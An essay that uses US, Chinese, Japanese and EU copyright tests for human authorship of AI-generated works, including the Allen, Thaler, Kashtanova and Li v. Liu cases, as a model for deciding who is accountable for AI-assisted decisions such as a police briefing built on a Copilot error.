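# Human authorship tests as a model for deciding who is accountable for AI-assisted decisions

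## Who answers for a decision that an AI helped to make

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person or case that an AI system's output and a human both helped to shape. A doctor makes one when she uses scan-reading software to diagnose a patient, and a recruiter makes one when he interviews only the candidates that an automatic filter let through. Being accountable for such a decision means having to explain it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. It is often hard to say who is accountable, because the person who signed the decision may have done little of the work behind it, and the people who did more may never have heard of the case.

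Copyright offices and courts have to decide how much a person must contribute to an AI system's output before the law treats the result as that person's own work. This minimum is called the authorship threshold, and in the United States it requires creative input from a human being. A similar test might settle whose decision an AI-assisted decision is. If typing one line into an image generator is too little to make someone the author of the picture, then perhaps clicking "approve" is too little to make an official the one who decided. But a picture can go without an author, whereas someone who loses a job or a course of treatment because of a wrong decision has been harmed whether or not any human contribution reached the threshold, and will want someone to answer for it.

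### Explaining, deserving blame and paying

"Who is responsible?" can be a request for an explanation, for a culprit or for money, and everyday speech rarely marks the difference.

Someone who owes an explanation must give their reasons to a person who has a right to ask for them. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses an old philosophical example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver still owes the family an answer, even if all he can truthfully tell them is that he did his best and failed. He does not deserve blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes blame as fitting when someone behaved wrongly and has neither a justification nor an excuse. Liability, the legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, is separate from both and can exist without personal fault. Under strict liability,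 proof that one took every care is no defence.

Suppose a hospital uses software to look for cancer cells in biopsy images. The supplier warns a manager that images from one model of microscope produce false alarms, and the manager forgets to pass the warning on. A doctor who doesn't know about the problem accepts a false alarm and tells a healthy patient that she has cancer. The doctor made the diagnosis, so she owes the patient an explanation. The manager deserves the blame, and the hospital pays the compensation. The doctor is responsible for the mistake only in the sense that she has to explain it. An authorship test sorts people into authors and non-authors, so anyone who applies it to decisions has to say which of these burdens the "author" should bear.

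### Control and knowledge

Blame is the most demanding of the three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that blame requires both control and knowledge, and that the two together are enough. The encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* gives one standard notion of control, under which a person has control over an action if she could have done otherwise.

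Under the knowledge condition, a person deserves blame for a harm only if, roughly, he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong and what might result. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. For example, John presses a button on the wall of a gym. This starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing and does not seem to deserve blame for her injury.

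An AI recommendation can weaken a person's control without removing it, because someone who is free to refuse it may still lack the time, the standing or a workable alternative. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme form of this in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds each time to pick a remedy or reject all those on offer. An AI system greyed out the remedies it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency every remedy led to a crash, so everyone had a failure to consider. Participants with a single option felt less morally responsible than the rest, saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt less well informed. There was no significant difference between having two options and having six.

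Participants reported these feelings after a simulation with no real consequences, and people can feel innocent when they are not. A smaller finding may be more useful. Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because refusing could not save the drone, as suggested by Faas and colleagues, who call such an option a pseudo-choice. An official may likewise have a button that overrides a system but be unable to get a better result by pressing it. She could have done otherwise by pressing it, but that is a poor reason for blaming her.

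An AI system can also limit what the person using it knows about a decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who uses a diagnostic system based on deep learning, which has learned from a large set of earlier cases instead of following rules written by people. She cannot see how it distinguishes positive results from negative ones, and to an important extent neither can its designers. She knows what the system recommends but not why, so she may have no good way of spotting a wrong recommendation.

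How far this excuses the doctor depends partly on how much foresight blame requires. Some philosophers hold that a person must have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to have foreseen that somebody might be harmed. If the system fails in a way that nobody had thought of, the doctor is not to blame under the stricter requirement, but she may be under the looser one, because everyone who uses such a system knows that it is sometimes wrong.

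On most accounts, ignorance is also no excuse when it is the person's own fault. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet without reading it, not knowing about the button does not excuse him, and a doctor who ignored the supplier's warnings is in much the same position. Some philosophers argue, however, that John deserves blame for throwing the booklet away only if he knew at the time that it was wrong, and people seldom think that when they throw booklets away. If these philosophers are right, deserved blame is much rarer than people suppose. Courts and employers assign blame without settling this question, but it arises for ignorance of any kind, so an excuse described as peculiar to AI may also apply in cases without AI.

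### The responsibility gap

If an AI system weakens both conditions for everyone involved, there may be nobody who meets them. A harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility is called a responsibility gap, a name Matthias gave the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

Matthias starts from the ordinary rule for machines. The operator answers for what a machine does as long as it works to the manufacturer's specification, and the manufacturer answers when it does not. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. This arrangement breaks down when machines keep learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that steers using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and a record of how hard the crossing was. It drives into a hole, although the operator gave no command that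 sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was suitable and correctly coded, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars, none of which was in the original program. Since neither of them had enough control over what the vehicle did, Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either responsible. Society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge.

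No human approved the vehicle's route, whereas an AI-assisted decision by definition involves a human. Matthias considers this possibility in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He calls it the "trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it, but sets this aside because the program was meant for places where no such expert is available. Experts now work with many AI systems, so the trivial solution is worth reconsidering. It works only if the expert can tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. Elsewhere in the article, Matthias writes that supervision is impossible when the machine has an informational advantage over the operator. In that case, the expert's signature identifies someone to hold responsible without giving that person any more knowledge or control.

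Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that there is a problem but think he described only part of it. His gap is a gap in blame, and it is older than learning machines, since large bureaucracies have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which none of them clearly deserved blame. The two writers add separate gaps in people's ability to explain what they did and in their readiness to prevent harm. They propose designing systems for meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that someone can trace its behaviour to a person who understands it. One might add that victims can still be compensated when there is a gap in blame, because a legislature can make a firm pay without asking whether anybody in it was at fault.

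Kiener goes further and denies that there is a gap. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if she caused it, or contributed to causing it, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. She need not be at fault, which is why the lorry driver must answer. Suppose Carol has written software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but that occasionally mistakes a brief break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres with less grip on wet surfaces. The car accelerates, skids and crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, and so, probably, must the testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators who had a hand in it. Kiener calls this abundance, and he sees a practical problem with it, because nobody can call all these people to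 account and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

This reply is more persuasive about explanations than about blame. The people who built and used the car cannot act as though the crash had nothing to do with them. Kiener anticipates the objection about blame and answers that, once a fair practice of answering is in place, blame is needed only if the inquiry finds a fault. He expects the duty to answer to encourage care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can systematically escape blame will take less care, and a duty that one can discharge with "I did my best" does not obviously meet that worry. Even the explanation may be thin, because, as Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence it would need.

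### What the human being did

So far "the human" has mostly meant a single doctor or operator, but people take part in AI-assisted decisions in very different ways. Some set the system up. The programmer of the lung-cancer program made it treat doubtful cells as cancerous, because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed tumour, and that choice affects every patient whose cells the program examines. Others prompt the system by telling it what to produce. A user may then choose among several outputs or edit the one she prefers. Somebody approves the result and so adopts it as their own, at least on paper. There may also be a supervisor who could step in at any point but does not.

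People who prompt AI systems have been doing a smaller and smaller share of the work. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, discuss systems that take many steps on their own to pursue a goal. The user of a research agent sets the question and uses the report, while the system picks the sources, weighs them where they conflict and arranges the findings. Two users who give it the same topic can get quite different reports. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that in many such cases nobody can separate the human contribution from the machine's, and that the law may have to treat the two as equivalent because there is no practical alternative. They apply this conclusion to liability as well as authorship.

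A dispute over a football match suggests that the record of who did what is sometimes clearer. In November 2025 Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without the Israeli club's supporters. According to Hansard (2026), the Home Secretary told Parliament that the city council had decided to ban them on the advice of a safety advisory group, which had acted on a recommendation by West Midlands Police. Some of the key police claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam came from a query to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to a parliamentary report quoted by Roch Valley Radio, and senior officers later repeated the false information to the group. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted the error after repeatedly denying that the force had used AI.

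The IOPC (2026), the police watchdog for England and Wales, is investigating five people, and the allegations differ with each person's role. A staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. A senior officer who led the work on the main briefing allegedly failed to make sure it was accurate, and Guildford, then the chief constable, may have failed to scrutinise it properly. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. Long before this, the Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, wrote to Guildford to ask on what basis the police had advised a ban that was formally the council's decision. The policing scholar John Fox recounts that Guildford has since retired under pressure over the affair.

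Investigators traced a false claim back to a search, although it took them months and hundreds of documents. The trace does not settle how much each person's part should count. The staff member who ran the search introduced the error but had no power to ban anyone, while the council, which had that power, was furthest from the search. The chief constable allegedly failed to act, and here the comparison with copyright looks strained, because nobody becomes the author of a text by failing to stop someone from writing it.

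There are four main views of who should be accountable for an AI-assisted decision. On the first, whoever shaped the substance of the decision answers for it. On the second, the person who holds the office or signs the decision answers for it, however little of it she produced. On the third, people answer only as far as they had real control, meaning that they could understand what the system was doing and change the result. On the fourth, the firms that build and deploy the system answer for the decision, because they determine what the system does and what its users can check.

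## The United States test for human authorship

In the United States, a person is the author of an AI-assisted work only as far as she determined its expressive elements, meaning the particular words, shapes, colours or arrangement, not the idea behind them. The Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, derives this test from court cases, most of them older than the technology, and applies it to one work at a time. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out, neither the Office nor any court has said exactly how much a person must do.

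### The cases behind the test

In the oldest case, *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a printing company argued that nobody could hold copyright in a photograph because a camera had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed. It defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and found that the portrait owed a good deal to the photographer, Napoleon Sarony. He had composed the scene by posing the sitter, arranging the costume, draperies and lighting, and evoking the expression he wanted.

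In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that a contribution needs only a slight amount of creativity to qualify for copyright. It rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which effort could earn a copyright. It also held that copyright protects only the parts of a work that are original to the author.

In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a nonprofit organisation had conceived a sculpture and commissioned an artist to make it, and the two disagreed about who the author was. The Supreme Court said that, as a general rule, the author is the person who turns an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. The artist was an author because he had sketched the design and carried it out. An appeals court reached a similar result that year in *S.O.S. v. Payday*. A woman had told programmers what tasks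 her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. The court held that she was not an author of the program because she had written none of the code.

An author can still leave the physical work to others if they make no creative decisions in carrying it out. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled a set of maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them. He could be the author of the result because the printer only had to transcribe what he had specified.

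How creative a work is and whose creativity it shows are therefore separate questions. The law requires very little creativity in a work, but someone who had it made by another may need to have contributed a lot to count as its author. An AI-generated picture can be strikingly original even if little of that originality came from the person who asked for it.

If no human contributed anything, there is no copyright. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named an AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its sole author, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler’s Bid*. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and Thaler lost in the district court and then, in 2025, in the federal appeals court in Washington. The appeals judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. For example,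 copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, which makes little sense if the author is a machine. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The appeals ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it. Because Thaler's application claimed no human contribution, the ruling did not settle how much would have been enough, as the law firm Munck Wilson notes in *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*.

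### What a person can contribute

The U.S. Copyright Office states its position most fully in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), which covers each kind of human contribution in turn.

Using AI only as an assistant does not affect copyright protection. Film studios, for example, use it to make actors look younger or to remove a crowd from a scene. The Office registered a recording that appears to feature Randy Travis, a country singer whose speech has been limited since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, performed the song, and an AI model converted his performance into Travis's voice while keeping its phrasing and articulation. People had made the expressive choices in the recording. The Office considers how someone uses a system, so the same program can count as an assistant in one project and a substitute for the artist in another.

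Writers who ask a chatbot for an outline and then write the text themselves are still its authors, because copyright does not protect ideas and it doesn't matter where an author gets them. This rule is harder to apply to decisions. An official who takes a verdict from an AI system and writes the letter herself would be the author of the letter, even though the harm comes from the verdict.

Prompts are the most disputed kind of contribution. The Office concludes that, with the technology generally available in January 2025, prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to count as its author. It treats them as instructions that convey ideas. As an illustration, it prompted Google's Gemini for a professional photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with more than a dozen requirements about the weather, lighting and focus.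 The picture included the cat, glasses and pipe but not the highly detailed wood that the Office had requested. Gemini also generated details that the prompt had not specified, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and facial expression, and a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

The Office infers from the gaps that the user did not control how her idea became a picture. She did not determine the cat's breed or pose, so the system must have. The second cat adds less to this argument than it seems to. Midjourney, another image generator, lets users fix the seed, which is the number from which the system starts, and then produces nearly the same picture each time. A user who did this would know what to expect but still would not have chosen the breed.

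The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that an author need not be able to predict the result. Jackson Pollock did not control exactly where his paint would land, but he chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and physically carried out those choices himself. A wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running cannot know when an animal will appear, but she has chosen the angle, location and exposure. In the Office's view, the user of an image generator has made too few such choices.

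A user has a stronger claim to authorship if she gives the system her own work. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses, fed the drawing into an AI system and asked for a photorealistic cyborg with flowers coming out of her head. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems. The Copyright Office registered the drawing to the extent that it was clearly perceptible in the output, but not the realistic lips or the lighting. The applicant for *Suryast* had supplied a photograph and told a system to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result because it did not clearly show the applicant's own work.

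People can also add authorship after the system has finished, by changing the output or by arranging several outputs creatively. Midjourney, for example, lets users regenerate only a selected part of an image, so they can turn a trail through a meadow into a stream. The Office thinks such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let users control where individual elements go. Whether a user has done enough to count as an author depends on the work. A combination of only two or three elements will generally not qualify.

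### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, has become the main test of whether prompting can amount to authorship. Allen entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's brief against him, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Each prompt produced four candidate images. Allen chose one, had Midjourney generate four variations on it and accepted one of those. He then corrected details in Photoshop and used other software to increase the resolution.

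His September 2022 application did not mention AI, but the prize had attracted national press coverage, and an examiner asked what prompts he had used. Allen would not reveal them, saying this could be like explaining a magic trick. Instead he described them in general terms, as covering the subject, tone, colours, composition, style and era. The examiner agreed that he had added some creative work of his own and offered to consider registering it if he disclaimed what Midjourney had generated. Allen declined. A timeline by the law firm McBrayer shows that the Office refused the application in December 2022 and rejected two requests for reconsideration in 2023, and that Allen sued in September 2024.

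Allen argues that 600 prompts easily meet the originality threshold and that using AI is no different from using a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. The government replies that Allen did nothing comparable to posing a sitter and arranging the costume and light. He did not claim, for instance, to have specified the number of people in the scene, the colours of particular dresses or the position of the light sources. The government does not object to machines as such, and it says originality was never the problem, since the Office had not found the picture insufficiently creative.

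Midjourney's guidance to users supports the government here. The company recommended short, simple prompts and warned that anything the user left out would be random. Someone who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake. Other prompts in the case file had similar results. One asked for a happy white bunny with low ears, but several of the four pictures it produced showed high ears, and at least one bunny looked unhappy.

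These examples do not show what Allen's own prompts achieved, and because he kept them secret, the U.S. Copyright Office could not compare them with his picture. The Office argues that the comparison was unnecessary because no written description of so complex an image could cover every important element. If an author had to determine everything in a work, this argument would also deny copyright to Sarony's photograph, since he did not design his sitter's face. But under the government's approach, a photographer has rights only in her own choices, not in a face or a church that she happened to photograph, and the government wants to treat Allen the same way.

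### Why approval does not make an author

Allen also argues that an artist may adopt a result he did not plan, which does not depend on the prompts having controlled anything. He relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings based on old paintings. The court remarked that an engraver with bad eyesight, or one startled by a clap of thunder, might change the picture by accident and then adopt the change as his own. Allen reasons that he can likewise adopt what Midjourney produced.

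The government answers that this passage was not part of the court's holding, and that in any case the engraver adopts a mark he made himself. Midjourney made all or nearly all of the image that Allen accepted. Allen is more like the builder in *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), who did not become the author of a floor plan by giving a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch and approving the finished plan. An author must conceive the expressive elements and execute them, and "approving the result is not enough".

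The Office had also rejected adoption in its 2025 report, drawing on objections from several scholars. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, argued that if he walked into a gallery with the idea of an elephant at sunset and found a painting that matched it, he would not be its painter. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo argued that adoption would assign authorship to the wrong person and in effect give adopters rights in ideas. Allen seems to accept part of this, since he concedes that picking a shell off a beach may not make anyone its owner.

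By the same reasoning, an official who only clicks "approve" is not the author of the decision, but she may still be accountable for it. Gervais would be responsible for hanging the elephant painting in his office even though he did not paint it, and a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it regardless of who wrote it.

### Dividing a work into human and machine parts

Allen could probably have registered his picture if he had claimed less of it. Copyright covers only what the author contributed, so an applicant must disclaim material she did not create if the work contains more than a trivial amount of it. A brief statement is enough, and she need not list her tools or work out percentages. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that this practice long predates AI. It was asking applicants to identify the new material in a work on its application forms as early as 1909, and anyone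 who registers an old novel with a new introduction must disclaim the novel. The disclaimer is meant to show courts and the public what the registration covers.

The best-known example involving AI is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kashtanova, the artist who drew the roses. The Office registered it and then discovered that Midjourney had produced the pictures, through trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". In 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covers the text, which Kashtanova wrote, and the selection and arrangement of the pictures and text, but not the individual pictures. A competitor who copied a whole page might therefore infringe the copyright, but one who copied a single unedited picture probably would not.

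Under the test, some parts of a work can therefore have a human author while the rest have none. This helps explain how the Office can be strict about prompts and yet have registered thousands of works made with AI. It also makes the analogy with decisions awkward. Kashtanova can own the words and not the pictures, but a patient receives one diagnosis and may be harmed by all of it. Copyright law does not need to decide which of several contributors should answer for the whole.

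### Whether detailed direction can amount to control

Critics mainly object that the Office has not explained why detailed, repeated direction never amounts to control. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office during its consultation that a person should count as the author if her instructions were detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception. The Motion Picture Association warned against a rule that prompts can never be enough for authorship, because future prompts might supply the substance of the output. A publishers' association compared someone who keeps prompting until the picture is right to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it matches his vision.

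The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the time spent on prompts is irrelevant under *Feist*, and that a revised prompt works in much the same way as a first one. It compares revising prompts to "re-rolling" the dice, since the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The Office relies on the cases about commissioned works, in which even detailed directions did not make the customer an author. It adds that a customer can at least oversee and understand what a human artist is doing, which is harder with an AI system.

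The comparison with dice is not quite fair to Allen, because a person who dislikes a picture can change the prompt to correct it, while a gambler's opinion of one throw has no effect on the next. The government notes in its brief that nothing in the record shows the first 623 prompts influencing how Midjourney processed the 624th, but they may well have influenced how Allen worded it. The government also states that at each stage he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. But elsewhere the brief describes the variations feature, which let his choice affect what came next by producing new images similar in style and composition to the one he had picked.

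Suppose a witness describes a face to a police artist and asks for corrections until the drawing matches her memory. She is probably not an author under *S.O.S. v. Payday*, because she has not drawn any of it. But the likeness depends heavily on her description, and if she deliberately described an innocent man, she would be the one to blame. Someone who repeatedly directs a work can therefore have some control over it, even if the Office is right that this direction does not make her an author.

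Kashtanova's drawing of roses raises a related difficulty. If she has rights in the parts of it that are visible in an AI-generated picture, it may seem that someone who describes a face in minute detail should have rights in the details that appear. The Office concedes that a very detailed prompt could contain the expressive elements a user wants, but answers that the prompt does not control how the system processes them. This answer is most plausible when a prompt is turned into a picture, because the system has to interpret a verbal description first, whereas the lines of a drawing can reappear in the output. It is less plausible when the output is also text. A user who asks a chatbot to change her story from the first person to the third may find most of her own sentences in the result, and in that case the Office treats the story as her contribution rather than a mere instruction.

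The Office sets a demanding standard. A user could become an author through prompts alone if she had so much control that the system's part was "rote or mechanical", like the printer's in *Andrien*. The Office says that users may one day have this much control, but it also thinks that systems that rewrite prompts automatically could reduce their control. It does not say how to measure progress towards the standard. Courts and agencies elsewhere, most clearly in China, have been more willing to count prompts and revisions in the user's favour.

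Allen's case may not settle much of this. It was still undecided on 7 July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared. The government argues that the court should interpret the statute for itself but should otherwise overturn the refusal only if it was unreasonable on the evidence then before the Office. Even if Allen wins, the government says, the court can only send the application back for the Office to reconsider. In a footnote to its brief, the government sets aside newer AI models, released in early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. A victory for the government would therefore confirm its view of Midjourney as Allen used it in 2022. Someone who tells a current system to move a lamp and leave everything else in place could still argue that she had the control Allen lacked.

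LSJ's *Who owns brainrot* describes a newer dispute, a trademark lawsuit in California that also involves a copyright claim to Tung Tung Tung Sahur, an AI-generated character based on an Indonesian slit drum that became popular on social media. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* reports that its creator made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts. On the Office's reasoning, prompts alone make neither this creator nor Allen, who used 624, an author, because the difference is only one of effort. Most people would probably still say that Allen has the better claim.

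## Copyright tests in China, Japan, Europe and the United Kingdom

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court recognised authorship in a picture that took far fewer attempts than Jason Allen's. Li, the claimant, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photographic-style portrait of a woman at dusk, and posted it online with the label "AI illustration". Liu used the picture to illustrate a poem about love and peach blossom, published on another platform. The court ordered Liu to apologise publicly and pay 500 yuan, about 70 US dollars. In the United States, where prompts alone are not enough for authorship, Li would probably have had no rights in the picture.

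### Choosing the model, the prompts and the settings

Li gave the court a video that recreated the process step by step. Li had downloaded two models that other users had shared, then typed a list of things the picture should contain, such as reddish-brown plaits, film grain and the light of the hour before sunset. A second, longer list named things to keep out, and Li had copied nearly all of it from an online forum. Li also set the picture's height, the number of steps the system should take and the seed. After seeing the first result, Li changed the weight of one model, lowered the seed by one and added words about pose and mood. The fourth picture in the video was the one in dispute.

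The court acknowledged that Stable Diffusion had "drawn" the lines and colours and that Li had not fully specified how. But in its view, Li had designed the woman and her presentation through the prompts and the layout through the settings, and the revisions reflected Li's taste and judgment. It added that a user's personal expression is easier to see when the instructions are specific and differ from other people's. During the trial, Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures. The court inferred that the result was not "mechanical", meaning one that anybody would reach by following the same formula.

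The U.S. Copyright Office drew nearly the opposite conclusion from its own demonstration, in which a repeated prompt produced a very different cat. The two demonstrations are compatible, because Li's showed that a user's choices affect the picture and the Office's showed how much those choices leave open. Both are true of most image generators, so the disagreement is about how much influence a person needs for copyright. Li's demonstration is also weaker than it looks, because subtracting one from the seed, an arbitrary number, produces a new picture too but doesn't express the user's taste.

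The two authorities also disagree about commissioned works. The Beijing court accepted that a customer who orders a painting is not normally its author, but said this is because the painter has a will of her own and puts her own judgment into the work. An AI model has no free will or legal personality, so it cannot be the author. Nor can its designer, who made the tool but had no part in this picture. Ruling out the model and its designer does not establish that the user is the author, since a picture may have no author. The court had a policy reason for recognizing the user as the author, which was to encourage people to create with new tools.

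The court also noted that the model's designer had given up any rights in the output through a licence. Under the same clause, users are "accountable for the Output you generate and its subsequent uses". The court relied only on the disclaimer of ownership, but the disclaimer of responsibility would not necessarily protect the designer against a third party harmed by the output, since that person never agreed to it.

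Chinese copyright law has a rule for organisations that links authorship to responsibility. It treats an organisation as the author of a work if the organisation directs the making of the work, the work represents the organisation's will, and the organisation bears responsibility for it. Because responsibility is one of the conditions of authorship, the rule cannot be used to determine who is responsible.

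### Records of the creative process

A later claimant in the same court also relied on a reconstruction, though of a different kind from Li's video, and lost. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, a content creator named Zhou sued a technology company, a former business partner, for using an AI-generated picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant in its promotions. The company replied that the two had worked out the materials and prompts together. Zhou had no records from the time. The court ruled for the company, an appeal court upheld the ruling, and the Beijing Internet Court announced it on 16 September 2025.

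Zhou instead offered a simulation made during the lawsuit, using the software to generate a description in words from the finished image. The court held that this described the pendant but did not reproduce the original prompts. Anyone with a copy of the picture could have done the same, including the company Zhou was suing. Li, by contrast, had supplied the models, prompts, settings and seed, and could regenerate the picture from them. Li also had an easier opponent, because Liu had found the picture through an internet search and offered no rival account of how it was made.

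A claimant in Beijing must now explain her creative thinking, what she told the system and how she selected and changed the results, and submit evidence of all this. Wang Yanjie, a judge who commented on the case, mentioned prompts, sketches and records of successive versions, selections and modifications as evidence, and advised creators to get into the habit of "leaving traces of the process". She thinks the burden of proof is the same as for any other work, but that courts need to look more closely at each case because making a picture with AI takes much less intellectual effort than painting one. Allen, who would not reveal his prompts, might well have lost under this rule too.

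Similar records would help establish who shaped an AI-assisted decision, such as the football ban in Birmingham. But an artist keeps records because she wants the credit, whereas an official may prefer to have none if they could expose her to blame. If missing records counted against whoever alleged that she had controlled the decision, as they counted against Zhou, she would benefit from having kept none. An accountability rule would therefore have to require the official or her employer to keep records, and count gaps against them.

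Records are also of limited use if they contain only general instructions. National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026) reports a case about six sets of Midjourney prompts for pictures of jellyfish, butterflies, mushrooms and other subjects in the manner of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. Someone had entered identical prompts from another Midjourney account, and the defendants had posted nearly identical pictures. The claimant sued over the prompts themselves, comparing them to screenplays. The court found that the prompts were unordered lists of common artistic terms, without grammar, narrative or individual expression, and conveyed only ideas. The claimant had also failed to prove that the defendants controlled the other account.

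This ruling may carry little weight as a precedent, and it does not contradict *Li v. Liu*, because the claim was about the words and not the pictures. But it makes the reasoning in *Li v. Liu* harder to defend, since Li's prompts were also largely a list of common terms. If such a list contains only ideas, then Li's expression in the picture must have come from something else, presumably the combination of models, settings, revisions and final choice. Claimants have a simpler case if they edit the output themselves. The UK government describes another Chinese ruling in favour of someone who generated an image and then changed it in editing software.

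### Japan's distinction between repetition and revision

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, published its view in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024). The guidance does not bind courts. It recommends looking at the whole process case by case, particularly the user's instructions, the number of attempts and the selection among outputs. Detailed instructions help establish copyright if they convey something close to creative expression, but a long prompt that supplies only ideas does not. Making many attempts and picking one output from several make no difference in themselves. A person who creatively alters the output can have copyright in what she added, but the alteration does not give her copyright in the rest.

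The agency accepts that a user may become an author by checking each output and revising her instructions in response, but a Japanese court would still have to decide whether those revisions contained expression or only more ideas. The U.S. Copyright Office gives such revisions far less weight.

### Free and creative choices in the European Union

Under EU law a work is original if it reflects its author's personality by expressing her free and creative choices. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, developed this standard, and national courts must interpret it uniformly. A work is not original if technical considerations, rules or other constraints left no room for creative freedom. For AI output to be original, the prompter must therefore have made free and creative choices that appear in it.

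In *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), the Munich local court (AG München) applied the standard to three logos that the claimant had made with a generative AI system. An acquaintance had copied them onto his website. The two men had been arguing about whether copyright covers AI output, and the claimant had told the acquaintance where to find the logos and warned him that unauthorised use could lead to a lawsuit. The court suspected that they partly wanted a legal opinion, but it decided the case and rejected the claim to all three logos.

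One logo, a laptop with a law book floating in front of it, came from a two-line request for something "simple but unusual". Another, an envelope in front of a building with columns, came from a carefully tested prompt of 1,700 characters. Most of that prompt described a modern, minimal and original design in general terms, and the claimant had let the system choose which colours to add. The court compared the prompt to a written order to a human designer, a comparison the Beijing court had rejected.

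The claimant had the strongest case for the third logo, which combined a handshake with a ringing bell. He chose one of four suggestions, then specified which hand should have darker skin and asked for a more feminine hand, finer details and a "more artistic" bell. AG München found that these requests either corrected errors or left the artistic decision to the system. The court required the creative elements in the prompts to dominate the output, so that the whole could count as the claimant's own creation. It considered his effort and his payment for the premium version irrelevant.

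Asking for a more feminine hand may not be merely technical, since a portrait photographer who posed a sitter's hand would be making a creative choice. The court's stronger point was that the system had already produced the main features and the claimant had only adjusted them. But the court did not explain how to tell when human elements dominate a picture.

The claimant in the handshake logo case would have had a good chance in Beijing, where he could have shown the court his prompts, his selection and several rounds of revision. Li would have had trouble in Munich, because words like "cool pose" leave most of the pose to the system. Li's best argument there would have been based on the models and settings, since AG München accepted that sufficiently individual presets, combined with selection if necessary, might make someone an author.

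Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?*, which defends the ruling, cites the painter Gerhard Richter's window in Cologne Cathedral as an example of enough control for authorship. A computer arranged the window's 11,263 glass squares partly at random. Richter had chosen 72 colours to match the medieval windows and decided how the patterns should mirror one another, and he changed the arrangement by hand where the squares formed numbers or faces. So an author can leave many details to chance if she sets the limits and corrects results that don't fit her plan. The window is more useful as an illustration than as a precedent, because nobody disputed that copyright protected it when it came before a Cologne appeal court in 2025.

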